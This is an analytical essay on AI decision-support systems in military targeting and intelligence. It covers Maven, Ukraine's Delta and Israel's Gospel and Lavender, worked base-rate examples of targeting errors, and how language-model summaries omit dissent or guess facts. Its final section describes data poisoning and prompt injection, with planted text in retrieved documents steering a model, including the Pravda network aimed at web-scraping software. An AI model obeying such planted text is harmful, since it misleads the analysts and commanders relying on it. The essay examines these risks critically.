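# AI decision-support systems in national security: how they speed up decisions and change what decision-makers see

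## What decision-support systems do and where they sit in the chain

A decision-support system is software that gives analyses, predictions or recommendations to a person who makes the decision. Armed forces and intelligence services use these systems to search drone video and satellite images, combine reports from many sources on one map, suggest targets and compare plans. The newer ones mostly rely on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which software learns patterns from large sets of examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. A person still makes the formal decision, but it comes late in a chain that runs from collecting data through every review and approval to the action. Software is now used at most stages of that chain.

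Systems differ in how close their output comes to a decision. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, distinguish description, prediction and prescription. A map of known enemy positions is description, a forecast of where an armoured column will move next is prediction, and a ranked list of positions to strike first, with a weapon for each, is prescription. Many systems do more than one of these. A user can check a description against other sources and a prediction against later events, but can assess a prescription only by using their own judgement of the same facts. Nadibaidze and colleagues are also wary of the word "support", because it implies that the software helps its user.

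### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Much of the international debate on military AI has concerned autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and strike targets without further human action. Such weapons need not contain any AI, and some classifications include landmines. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), compares these weapons with decision-support systems. An autonomous weapon operates only during a mission, whereas decision-support software can operate at every stage, from drawing up target lists to assessing damage. An autonomous weapon also carries out a general decision that people made in advance, such as to attack any radar of a given type, while decision-support software leaves the decision on each target to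 its user.

Mistakes therefore lead to harm differently in autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. If image-recognition software in an autonomous weapon labels a civilian truck as a rocket launcher, the weapon will strike the truck unless something prevents it. In a decision-support system, the same mistake leads to a strike only if a person accepts the label and acts on it. Precautions for autonomous weapons focus on limiting the target type, area and duration of an attack, or on providing a switch to stop it. Blanchard and Bruun argue that precautions for decision-support systems have to focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard a wrong output.

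The distinction is less clear in practice than on paper. The American Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which an operator engages each target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages targets automatically. The same equipment can therefore be either sort of system, depending on its settings and the orders of the day. Critics also question the distinction when a person approves every strike. The legal scholars Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey, whom Nadibaidze and colleagues quote, warn that AI may give "the (sometimes incorrect) impression of only assisting" people when it in fact replaces them. An officer who approves a long list quickly, without seeing the evidence behind it, may contribute little more than formal approval. Even an attentive officer chooses among the targets that the software displays.

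I would not be right to conclude from this that the distinction is empty.

A human approval step gives someone the chance to stop an error, and an autonomous weapon requires no such step once it is active. Whether the approver does stop errors is an empirical question that depends on their time, information and authority.

### The targeting cycle and the intelligence cycle

Armed forces follow a set procedure, the targeting cycle, for finding, checking, approving and striking a target and assessing the result. In the six-phase version taught by the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, commanders set objectives, staff develop and prioritise targets and analyse which capabilities suit them, the commander decides and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the mission, and analysts assess the outcome. This works for targets that stay in place, such as a bridge or a headquarters. For targets that move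 or appear unexpectedly, forces run a quicker sequence within the execution phase: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. This sequence is colloquially called the "kill chain", according to The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*. The wording of the sequence goes back to 1996, when General Ronald Fogleman, chief of staff of the US Air Force, predicted that forces would become able to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves". "Engage" and "assess" were added later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

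Finding means noticing a possible target, and software does this mostly by detecting objects. A model trained on labelled pictures marks vehicles, ships or guns in video and satellite images, so analysts need not watch every minute. In October 2025 Ukraine's defence minister, Denys Shmyhal, said one such detector was 70 per cent accurate and had an average detection time of 2.2 seconds, according to Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025). A single accuracy figure does not distinguish a detector that misses three tanks in ten from one that raises three false alarms in ten, though the two do quite different harm. Software can also search for people by their behaviour. Skynet, a US National Security Agency programme, reportedly scored mobile-phone users in Pakistan on their travel and contacts to pick out possible couriers for terrorist groups.

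Forces fix a target by establishing what and where it is. In a note to NATO's targeting doctrine (2022), Italy places positive identification of fast-arising targets in this step. Software helps through data fusion, which combines several sources, such as a blurred shape in an image and a radio signal from the same spot, into one estimate or display. Forces then track the target to keep its position current. According to press accounts cited by Blanchard and Bruun, Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system uses phone locations to alert operators when a person they have already selected as a target arrives at a given place.

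Most of the judgement falls in the step called "target", when commanders decide whether a strike is lawful and worthwhile, which target comes first and which weapon to use. Software can rank possible targets, estimate the harm to civilians nearby and match weapons to targets. The Maven Smart System, the main American platform, has shown potential targets in yellow boxes and no-strike zones in blue ones. Pentagon officials have also demonstrated a tool within it that recommends which bombers and munitions to assign. One American start-up has advertised a chatbot, based on a language model, that helps users choose a munition.

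In the "engage" step, decision-support software can carry the order to fire, though it does not fire the weapon itself. The Ukrainian tablet program Kropyva sends a target's coordinates to the nearest artillery battery. *Ukraine's AI war room just got real* (Euromaidan Press, 2025) describes how units assign strikes on a shared map using Target Hub, a module of Ukraine's battlefield platform, Delta. Troops then upload video of their strikes to Delta, and specialists at Brave1, a state defence-technology programme, verify the hits. Delta also supplies most of the five million annotated images that Ukraine uses to train its detection software, according to *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026), so what troops record in one battle affects what the software detects in later ones.

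In the intelligence cycle, which runs alongside targeting, officials set a question, agencies collect data, staff process it into usable form, analysts interpret it, and reports go back to the officials, who ask new questions. The two overlap heavily. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel perform 85 to 90 per cent of targeting work. The pressure to automate is greatest in processing, because sensors collect more than people can read or watch. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaConstellation, a product of the American software company Palantir that merges feeds from satellites, radars, ship transponders and social media. Image models pick out vehicles and buildings, and language software extracts places, actors and apparent intentions from text. Palantir says users can also set automatic alerts and ask questions in plain English.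 An intelligence report and a target nomination may therefore start from the same machine output, in which case one does not independently confirm the other.

Software has made less progress at the top of the targeting cycle, where leaders set overall goals. Blanchard and Bruun judged in 2025 that meaningful AI support there was more aspiration than reality, though they acknowledged that AI used in war games might influence those goals indirectly.

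### History and present scale

Wood and colleagues date decision-support software to the 1970s, when developers relied on intricate decision trees and gradually built more expert knowledge into them. In the late 2000s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran Deep Green, a project to help army commanders foresee the results of plans they still drew up themselves. One component, Blitzkrieg, simulated how a plan might unfold, and another, Crystal Ball, rated the possible futures by likelihood, usefulness and flexibility. Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in April 2017, applied machine learning to drone video. Until then, analysts had watched the video themselves, and by 2019 American drones in the Middle East had gathered more than 4 million hours of it. By the end of 2017 the software was supporting operations against Islamic State. Google took part but did not renew its contract after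 employees protested in 2018. Other companies, chiefly Palantir, continued the work.

The Maven Smart System grew out of that project. It now combines object detection from drone video with satellite imagery, troop records, logistics and supply data (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). About 50,000 people used it in January 2026 and more than 100,000 in September, after the war against Iran began, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at the conference where Mazol spoke that Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

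Not all of those users work on targeting, since Maven also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). In October the Marine Corps told units at all levels to give authorised personnel accounts, and the Coast Guard is pursuing the system too (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). That may leave staff with fewer separate views of a situation to compare when checking for mistakes.

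Delta is the Ukrainian counterpart. The military-technology group Aerorozvidka first developed it in 2015, and by August 2025 Ukraine was using it at every level of its defence forces. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in *The DELTA combat system has been deployed across all levels* that it was then supporting the targeting of more than 2,000 enemy assets a day. The ministry also reported, in *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, that troops logged more than 200,000 drone strikes in Delta in June 2026. Averre reports that the monthly total had reached 257,264 by October, counting strikes that hit their target whether or not they destroyed it.

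AI's share of this work is harder to establish. Delta carries more than 75,000 video streams a day, according to the ministry. Its Avengers detection software analyses more than 100,000 a month, according to Averre. If both figures count streams the same way, automatic detection covers roughly one in twenty.

Other armed forces are buying or borrowing these platforms. NATO acquired its own version of Maven in 2025. The British army uses Palantir's technology, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026), and the British government announced a partnership with the company in September 2025 to develop AI for decision-making and targeting. Twelve British defence companies have also gained access to Ukraine's AI-training platform. Germany is set to become the first NATO country to use Delta, though without Ukraine's combat data (Mukhina, *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA*,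 2026). Israel has its own systems, including Gospel and Lavender, which reportedly proposed targets in Gaza. Russian state media describe an automated command system, Acacia-M, but Nadibaidze and colleagues found little information on what Russian forces use in Ukraine. Chinese military writers discuss "intelligentised" warfare at length, but there is little public evidence about which systems Chinese units use.

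### Claimed benefits and the two main risks

Supporters of these systems start from the volume of battlefield information, which passes through dozens of systems that often cannot share it quickly, so commanders may wait hours or even days for it. The Insider credits Palantir's software with shortening that wait in Ukraine. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *AI assistant for DELTA is now available to all users* that AI saves Ukrainian analysts up to 90 per cent of the time they spend searching images for targets. Supporters also expect more consistent decisions and better protection of civilians, for example because software can map critical infrastructure and so improve estimates of collateral damage. Many of these claims come from the armed forces that use the software and the companies that sell it. The time savings are the most concrete claim, but they concern the search for targets,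 and finding targets faster does not in itself make an analyst better at judging which ones to strike.

Commanders can use the time that software saves to examine each target more closely or to take on more targets. If they take on more, the people who review and approve strikes have more cases to judge and less time for each.

The other risk is that users see only what the system has detected, merged and ranked, and may have no sign of what it left out. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists several reasons why this output can mislead: conditions that differ from the training data, scarce data on combat, deception by the enemy, and forecasts of human behaviour, for which accurate models do not exist. An enemy's next move is uncertain whatever software a commander has, but a ranked list or a fluent summary can make it look certain. Faster decisions make this worse, because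 checking the output means opening the original video or asking for a second source, and an officer may not have the minutes that either takes.

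## How data become the picture a commander sees

A symbol on a commander's map is the result of several steps. Sensors or intercepts provide data, a model scores the data by how closely they resemble past examples, and analysts look at whatever scores above a threshold. Fusion software then combines the result with data from other sources, and the display draws an icon. Each step discards information, and early errors are hard to see later.

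A hypothetical shopkeeper in a city at war belongs to a neighbourhood chat group with 200 members, one of them a known militant. Since the bombing began, he has changed his phone and moved house twice. An intelligence service that monitors the city's telephone network picks up his messages.

### From an intercept to a score

The service now knows whom he writes to, when, and roughly where he is, but not why he joined the group. It also holds more data on him than on a neighbour without a phone, and the more data it holds on someone, the more chances that person has to resemble a suspect, regardless of what they have done. A closely monitored district can therefore look more dangerous than one the service has neglected.

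Software that interprets messages can miss some of their meaning. Hamas members often used *batikh*, the Arabic word for watermelon, as code for a bomb. According to a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, Israeli software could not distinguish these coded calls from conversations about the fruit. An internal Israeli audit also found that some of the military's Arabic-language tools misunderstood slang.

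To score the shopkeeper, the service needs a model trained on labelled examples. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes how this probably works in Lavender, an Israeli system that rates people in Gaza on their suspected membership of armed groups. In February 2023 the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave a presentation on a tool "for finding new terrorists", which Human Rights Watch takes to be Lavender or something built on the same technology. In the method, called positive-unlabelled learning, developers give an algorithm a set of people whom the military already suspects and leave everyone else unlabelled. The algorithm identifies which characteristics are more common among the suspects, then searches for other people who share them.

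The labels record past suspicion, which may have been wrong. Human Rights Watch points out that Israel defines terrorism broadly and has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as "terrorist groups". A model that learned from such labels would apply an equally broad definition. The unlabelled group mixes civilians with unidentified fighters. Developers cannot tell from the data alone how many such fighters there are, so they have to assume a number before they can read a score as a probability.

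Training data may lack some of the most useful examples. After the 2021 war in Gaza, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a think-tank, reported that Israel's target-finding software had data on targets but not on non-targets. The military had thrown away the material that analysts examined and judged harmless. A model without those cases has little chance to learn how a suspicious-looking civilian differs from a fighter.

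Image detectors are prone to the mismatch between training and combat conditions that CSET listed. A detector trained on Ukrainian footage, which shows mostly Russian vehicles in fields and tree lines, may do much worse in a desert town. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned and commented on, warns that machine-learning systems can fail in ways testers could not anticipate, and that one such error can carry through all of a system's later functions. In *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024), the lawyer Jimena Viveros Álvarez imagines a system that learns from one fighter's misuse of a school bus to treat all school buses as military. She also warns that biased data could lead a system to classify all civilian men as combatants.

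Records also go out of date. Human Rights Watch examined code that the Israeli military had put online, apparently by mistake, and found population figures for Gaza that matched a ten-year-old census. Press reports attribute the 2026 American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, to outdated intelligence.

The shopkeeper scores high. People familiar with Lavender told the Post that a person's score could rise if he shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changed his address and phone number, or appeared in Hamas files. Chat groups and house moves are proxies for membership, which the service cannot observe. Some fighters do change phones to avoid surveillance. But in October 2023 Israel told everyone in northern Gaza, more than a million people, to leave, and from then on a change of address was weak evidence of membership. A model that learned the pattern before the war would still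 count it. A score of 83 also doesn't show whether it came from a man's name in Hamas files or from a chat group and two house moves.

### Thresholds and base rates

Somebody has to set the threshold at which a score deserves attention, and Human Rights Watch reports that military officers did this for Lavender. The meaning of a given threshold depends heavily on the base rate, which here is the share of the population who really are fighters.

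Suppose that 1,000,000 people live in the shopkeeper's city and that 10,000 of them, or 1 per cent, are fighters. The model catches 90 per cent of the fighters, which is 9,000 people. It also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 990,000 others, which is 49,500 people. Only about 15 per cent of the 58,500 people on the list are fighters. The developer could truthfully call the model 95 per cent accurate, because it classifies about 950,000 of the million people correctly.

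If the model wrongly flags only 0.5 per cent of the others, the list contains 9,000 fighters and 4,950 mistakes, so 65 per cent of it is right. Catching the same number of fighters with a tenth of the mistakes normally takes a better model or better data, because a stricter threshold also misses more fighters.

Under pressure for more targets, officers lower the threshold, and the names this adds are much less likely to be right than those already on the list. Say they lower the better model's threshold until it catches 95 per cent of fighters and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else. The list gains 500 fighters and 14,850 other people, so about 3 per cent of the new names are right. An officer who still relies on the old figure of 65 per cent will greatly overestimate how many of the new names are fighters.

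The base rate also depends on whom the analysts search, so a model that is terrible at finding suspects can still be a reasonable aid for checking them. Suppose analysts run the original model, which wrongly flags 5 per cent of non-fighters, only on 10,000 people whom other evidence already implicates, and 30 per cent of those people are fighters. The model then flags 2,700 fighters and 350 others, so 89 per cent of its flags are right, as long as they do not simply repeat the evidence that put people in the group.

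### Fusion and false corroboration

A second source can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the model's, meaning that it is no more likely to flag a civilian because the model did. If such a source is as accurate as the model, the two agree on 8,100 fighters and 2,475 others, so 77 per cent of the people they both flag are fighters. If the second source merely repeats the first, an analyst still sees two sources in agreement, but both flag the same 58,500 people and the share of fighters stays at 15 per cent.

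| Evidence against each person | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One source, 5% of others wrongly flagged | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| One source, 0.5% of others wrongly flagged | 9,000 | 4,950 | 65% |
| Two independent sources, 5% wrongly flagged by each | 8,100 | 2,475 | 77% |
| The 5% source and a copy of it | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |

Full copies are probably rarer than partial ones, such as reports from two agencies that rely on the same informant or outputs from two models that learned from the same labels. With partial copies, the probability lies between 15 and 77 per cent, and nobody can calculate it without knowing where each item came from. Shared platforms make the overlap harder to notice. "Today everyone is holding the same system with the same data," Colonel Rotem Bashi, who commands an Israeli military software unit, says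 in Ynetnews' *Seconds that save lives*. He meant it as praise, and a common picture does help units coordinate, but when two headquarters agree after reading the same record, their agreement doesn't confirm it.

A source can also be independent without providing the evidence analysts need. Analysts may find that the shopkeeper's phone is at his registered address, and a camera may match his face to the photograph on file. Both results suggest that he is the man in the file and that he is at home, but neither helps establish whether he is a fighter. According to the Post, Israeli soldiers in Gaza used facial recognition to match live pictures of people in their homes with images in the Lavender database. The matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody had checked whether the people were still active members of an armed group.

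### Gospel and Lavender

The Gospel, or *Habsora* in Hebrew, looks mainly for places. It uses hundreds of algorithms to search intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks for tunnels, rockets and other military sites. According to Human Rights Watch, its targets also include the family homes of suspected militants. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the target database. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day.

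Lavender rates people. Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (+972 Magazine, 2024) revealed its existence, using interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war, and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. One officer said he spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a strike, just to make sure the target was male.

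Much of the later coverage rests on the same testimony and adds no new evidence. +972 shared the testimony with the Guardian, and Fortune (2024) and others then reported it. The Post interviewed more than a dozen people, and the New York Times more than 100 soldiers and officials, so their investigations come closer to independent confirmation, although some of the sources may overlap. Nearly all the sources spoke anonymously. Describing military technology without permission is a crime in Israel, and in October 2026 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu ordered action against soldiers in a film about these systems (Akram-Boshar, *Netanyahu orders investigation and prosecution of Israeli soldiers in NAZA*, 2026).

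The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject the central claims. The IDF told the Guardian that it had no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one, and called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. In a longer statement (2024, updated October 2026), the IDF says that Lavender and the Gospel both work from material that analysts have already assessed and categorised. It says that the Gospel suggests where an analyst might look, and that neither tool may be the sole basis for a target. By its account, an analyst must examine the evidence independently, an intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides on the strike. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale.

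Part of this dispute is about what Lavender is for. Its errors may be few if it only organises intelligence on people whom analysts already had good reason to suspect, because the base rate in that group is high. But if it searches the whole population for new suspects, as the Unit 8200 presentation suggests, the calculation in the 1 per cent example applies. Outside access to the system could settle the question, but Israel has not allowed it, as David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, told The National (2024).

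The other part of the dispute is whether soldiers followed the rules. Both sides could be right, because an army can require independent checks and still have units that skip them. Patrick Kingsley's investigation for the New York Times, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters* (2024), found that practice varied. Some officers confirmed a man as a militant only after overhearing him discuss his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units, a listing in Lavender was enough. The military denied that this was policy and said superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

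The Post's sources said that before the war a Lavender prediction needed support from two pieces of human intelligence. The military cut this to one at the start of the war, and some soldiers attacked people with none. The real error rates are not public, but the worked example illustrates the possible effect. If each piece of human intelligence were as good as the model and independent of it, a prediction would be right 98 per cent of the time with two confirmations, 77 per cent with one, and 15 per cent with none.

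Checking that a target is male helps much less. About half of any population is male, so the check can remove only about half of the wrong flags. In the example, it would raise the share of correct flags from 15 to 27 per cent, and by less if the model already flagged mostly men. Other reviews were more thorough, and the Post was told that vetting took from three minutes to five hours. A long review helps only if the analyst consults evidence that the model has not already used. People also tend to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong.

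The 10 per cent error rate is also hard to interpret. According to Ynetnews, it came from a random sample, after which the IDF approved Lavender for extensive use. The Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, concludes that the system may have misidentified thousands of civilians. Ten per cent of the 37,000 people marked is 3,700, but it is not known how many of those the military attacked. The rate was also measured at one threshold, and a lower threshold would have raised it.

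How the checkers decided who was a fighter is open to question. If 1 per cent of a population are fighters and a model finds 90 per cent of them, its list can be 90 per cent right only if it wrongly flags no more than about one civilian in a thousand. A good model with rich data might manage that. But if the checkers relied on the same files the model learned from, they would have counted any errors it picked up from those files as correct.

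### The limits that commanders accepted

Many civilians would have died even if every target had been correctly identified. Kingsley reports that on 7 October 2023, hours after the Hamas-led attack on Israel, the Israeli military leadership authorised mid-ranking officers to endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. In earlier wars, officers had approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilian would be harmed, and had rarely accepted a risk to ten or more. The 7 October order also let officers target the lowest-ranking fighters, and the military counted lookouts and suspected Hamas money changers as targets.

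Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in the militant group Palestinian Islamic Jihad, was a target under both sets of rules. In 2014 the military warned his neighbours by telephone and dropped a small projectile on his roof before it destroyed his home, and nobody died. On 10 October 2023 it gave no warning before bombing the house where he was visiting his family. The strike killed him and 20 of his relatives, according to his brother. The military had identified its target correctly both times, so a more accurate model would not have prevented the deaths.

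Omand's general conclusion is that things go wrong "because human beings have the wrong rules", not because machines malfunction. Sebastian Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an opinion article in +972, agrees that the demand for more targets came from leaders but gives the software a larger role. According to a press account he cites, the chief of staff told a cabinet meeting two days into the war that 1,500 targets had been struck. Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and was told that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000. Ben Daniel argues that AI supplied the additional targets and made mass bombing look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions.

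Kingsley's reporting supports the part about the gap. The air force used up much of its database of vetted targets within days, and officers turned to automated systems because there were too many phone calls to follow by hand. It is harder to show that the bombing could not have reached that scale without AI, since the looser rules had already made thousands more people and places eligible as targets. The rules and the software increased each other's effects, because permission to strike low-ranking militants at home would have had less effect if nobody could find them, and a long list of their names would have been little use under the old limits on civilian harm.

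### Are human analysts any better?

Defenders of these systems can fairly reply that people are biased too. The labels that skew a model came from people, and analysts in a war may be angry, tired or grieving. One Israeli officer, quoted in Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*, said everyone around him had lost people on 7 October and that "the machine did it coldly". Developers can also test a model on thousands of past cases and measure its errors by district or age group, which would be very difficult with several hundred analysts.

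Analysts make partly different mistakes, so a colleague may notice them, whereas a single model makes the same mistake wherever the military uses it. There is little evidence on whether analysts or models do better. The Post describes an audit in which a language tool was less accurate than a human officer would have been. The IDF says its tools reduce errors but gives no figures. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence think-tank, accepts that AI could improve targeting but judges that Israel has used it more for speed than for accuracy.

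A better argument for fusion is that disagreement between sources can expose an error. In the earlier example, the shopkeeper flagged by the model has a 15 per cent chance of being a fighter. If he is then checked against a second, independent source of the same quality and not flagged, that probability falls to about 2 per cent. A system that combines the two results quickly could save his life, but only if it shows the disagreement and an analyst has time to look at it. The ICRC recommends that designers let users check an output against another source.

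People can also notice things that no model has a category for. Before 7 October, an experienced Israeli analyst found Hamas's plans for breaking into Israel but could not get a meeting with Unit 8200's top commanders in time. Two former senior commanders told the Post that the unit's emphasis on technology had weakened a culture in which junior analysts could take warnings straight to its leaders. The case suggests that a unit should keep some route to its commanders that bypasses the software. Armies ignored good analysts long before they had machine learning, however, so it does not prove that AI was to blame.

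### From a score to a symbol, and back into the data

The shopkeeper appears on the commander's map as a coloured marker on a building. The marker looks the same whether his probability of being a target is 15 or 77 per cent, and whether somebody last checked his address this morning or two years ago. Such symbols are useful because a commander with hundreds of objects to follow cannot read a page on each. But they show only target or no target, even when the evidence supports a range of possibilities.

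A confidence score is of limited help to a commander. The ICRC gives the example of a system that reports with 85 per cent confidence that a vehicle is an enemy battle tank posing a threat, and recommends a long-range artillery strike. The 85 per cent could refer to the type of vehicle, its allegiance or the threat. If it applied separately to each, and the three were independent, the chance that all of them were right would be 61 per cent. Nor does the score measure whether a strike is the best response. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* describes a better display, in which each entry on a ranked target list comes with its confidence level, its sources and an estimate of collateral damage. Commanders need the sources most, because without them they cannot tell whether matching reports confirm one another or repeat the same source. Israeli commanders often lacked even basic information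 about sources. A former senior official told the Post that their reports did not distinguish an algorithm's findings from a human's, and he doubted that the people who wrote the reports always knew the difference.

Israel's estimates of civilian presence lost their uncertainty in much the same way. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors and compared phone use in each with pre-war levels to estimate how many residents remained. Officers typically assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as the area around it. A soldier told the Post that his unit's software showed a green light if estimated occupancy was 25 per cent or less, low enough for the case to go to a commander for a decision.

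People could still be in a block that had a green light. A block with 80 pre-war residents and 25 per cent occupancy would still have 20 people in it. The method missed children without phones and anyone whose battery was flat, and power cuts were constant. It also did not account for displaced families who had crowded into the remaining buildings. The estimate could also be hours old. In November 2023 the air force tried to kill a money changer seven hours after officers had last checked where he was and who was with him. He had left, and the strike killed two women.

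American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts about the model, and Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use drones to look for civilians. The Israeli military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, 11 officers told Kingsley, so it had almost no means of checking the estimates against the results of its strikes.

Missing results do further damage if strikes become training data. Ukraine reuses its strike footage to train detectors, which works reasonably well for vehicles because the video shows whether the target was a tank. But a video of a dead man in a ruined house does not show whether he was a fighter. If the military records him as one because he was the target, the next model learns from the previous model's mistake. It is not publicly known whether Israel retrains Lavender this way, but a wrong label can raise other people's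 scores even without retraining. Suppose a strike kills the shopkeeper and his file lists him as a militant. The other 198 civilians in his chat group now share it with two people listed as militants instead of one, and their scores go up.

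## What language models add: summaries, answers and draft plans

Language models now help to write the reports that commanders and officials read. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). No human took part in writing it, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). Ellis expects all the agency's analysis platforms to include AI "co-workers" within two years, which will help draft key judgments, edit text and compare drafts with the agency's professional standards. He said the software would not "do the thinking for our analysts", but drafting a key judgment is a large part of that thinking, and an analyst who is given a draft starts from an answer instead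 of from the evidence.

### From a question to an answer

Language models learn mostly from public text, so an agency has to connect them to its classified files, usually through retrieval-augmented generation. Software cuts each document into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for passages about similar subjects. When an analyst types a question, the software converts it in the same way, finds perhaps 20 passages with the closest numbers, and gives them to the model along with the question. The model then writes an answer, often citing the passages. Some tools also let the model run further searches before it answers. A report that no search finds has no effect on the answer, however important it is.

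Suppose an analyst asks whether a foreign brigade has moved to the border for an exercise. The agency holds 200 relevant reports: 190 describe an exercise and 10 describe signs of an attack, such as field hospitals stocking up on blood. If the software picked 20 reports at random, it would have about a one in three chance of missing all 10 warnings. A real search may do worse, because the question contains the word "exercise" and a report on blood supplies may not mention the brigade. An analyst who asked about preparations for an attack would get different passages and perhaps the opposite answer.

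A language model cannot draw on documents that the analyst isn't cleared to see or that nobody has put on the network, and its answer reads just as smoothly when half the evidence is missing. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a CSET study of two kinds of American military planning, found that individual units held much of the necessary data, often in PowerPoint slides or their own spreadsheets.

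### What summaries leave out

Even when a system finds the right reports, its summary may leave out important points. *ARC* (2025) tested models' summaries of long documents and found that every model omitted some of the important arguments. It treated these omissions as a bigger problem than made-up claims. Newer models don't always omit less. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about software, because it was more likely to omit key facts (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

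Dissenting views are especially easy to lose in a summary. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans on ten public questions and had 18 language models summarise them. The summaries systematically under-represented minority views. One reason, according to *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026), is that many summarising systems rely on how often a view appears. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) warns that a speaker may also get less space because of when they spoke.

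These experiments used public opinions and debates, not intelligence reports. A view that few people hold may deserve less space in a summary of public opinion, but in intelligence, the number of reports supporting a view is a much worse guide to how much space it deserves. All 190 reports of an exercise might go back to one deceived informant, while the 10 warnings might come from people who saw the blood supplies arrive. An analyst can ask separately for the evidence against the main conclusion, which should help, but only if the search finds that evidence.

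### Invented facts and hidden doubt

A language model can also state things that appear in no document. Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they do not have the correct answer to a factual question. In November 2026 the rate was 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their maximum effort setting. Astra guessed this often despite ranking second of all models for factual knowledge. The firm had revised the questions the month before, so older rates are not directly comparable.

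The 59 per cent is a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly, not of all its answers. If a model answers 70 questions in 100 correctly and guesses on 59 per cent of the other 30, it gives about 18 wrong answers and declines to answer 12 questions. Roughly one in five of its answers is then wrong. Retrieved documents should lower that figure, because the model can take facts from them. The risk remains when the documents do not contain the answer, which is common in intelligence work.

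Readers have little to help them tell which of a language model's answers are guesses. A human analyst with little evidence will often write hesitantly or ask a colleague, but a model can write as confident a paragraph from one weak report as from thirty good ones.

The wording of a question can also bias the answer. In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024), a serving American intelligence analyst, imagines a surveillance team watching a man who drives through red lights, goes the wrong way down a one-way street and stops at the roadside. A model might summarise this as driving "evasively", which is already an interpretation. McMahon suggests asking the model what the behaviour means "in the context of an espionage investigation". That wording favours counter-surveillance as an explanation over drink, illness or unfamiliarity with the city. An analyst could ask again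 without mentioning espionage and check whether the model reaches the same conclusion.

### Planted sources

Some of the material that models learn from or retrieve may come from an opponent. McMahon lists data poisoning, which corrupts the data behind a model, and prompt injection, in which text in a document acts as an instruction to the model. A false story that enters the training data may affect answers for years, and developers will struggle to find it. If the story is on a page that an agency's software retrieves, it can affect an answer the same day, but the analyst can see the page in the references and exclude it.

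The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish Russian state media in many languages. Few people visit the sites, so some researchers think their main purpose is to reach software that collects text from the web. A story is easy to copy, and if a summariser gives the most weight to whatever appears most often, a hundred copies can look like the majority view. Classified systems are also exposed, because agencies use public material alongside secret reports.

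It is hard to say how often such an attack would succeed against an intelligence tool. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of AI tools for analysing public information, found that researchers had demonstrated many systems but rarely tested them against deliberate deception or with human analysts.

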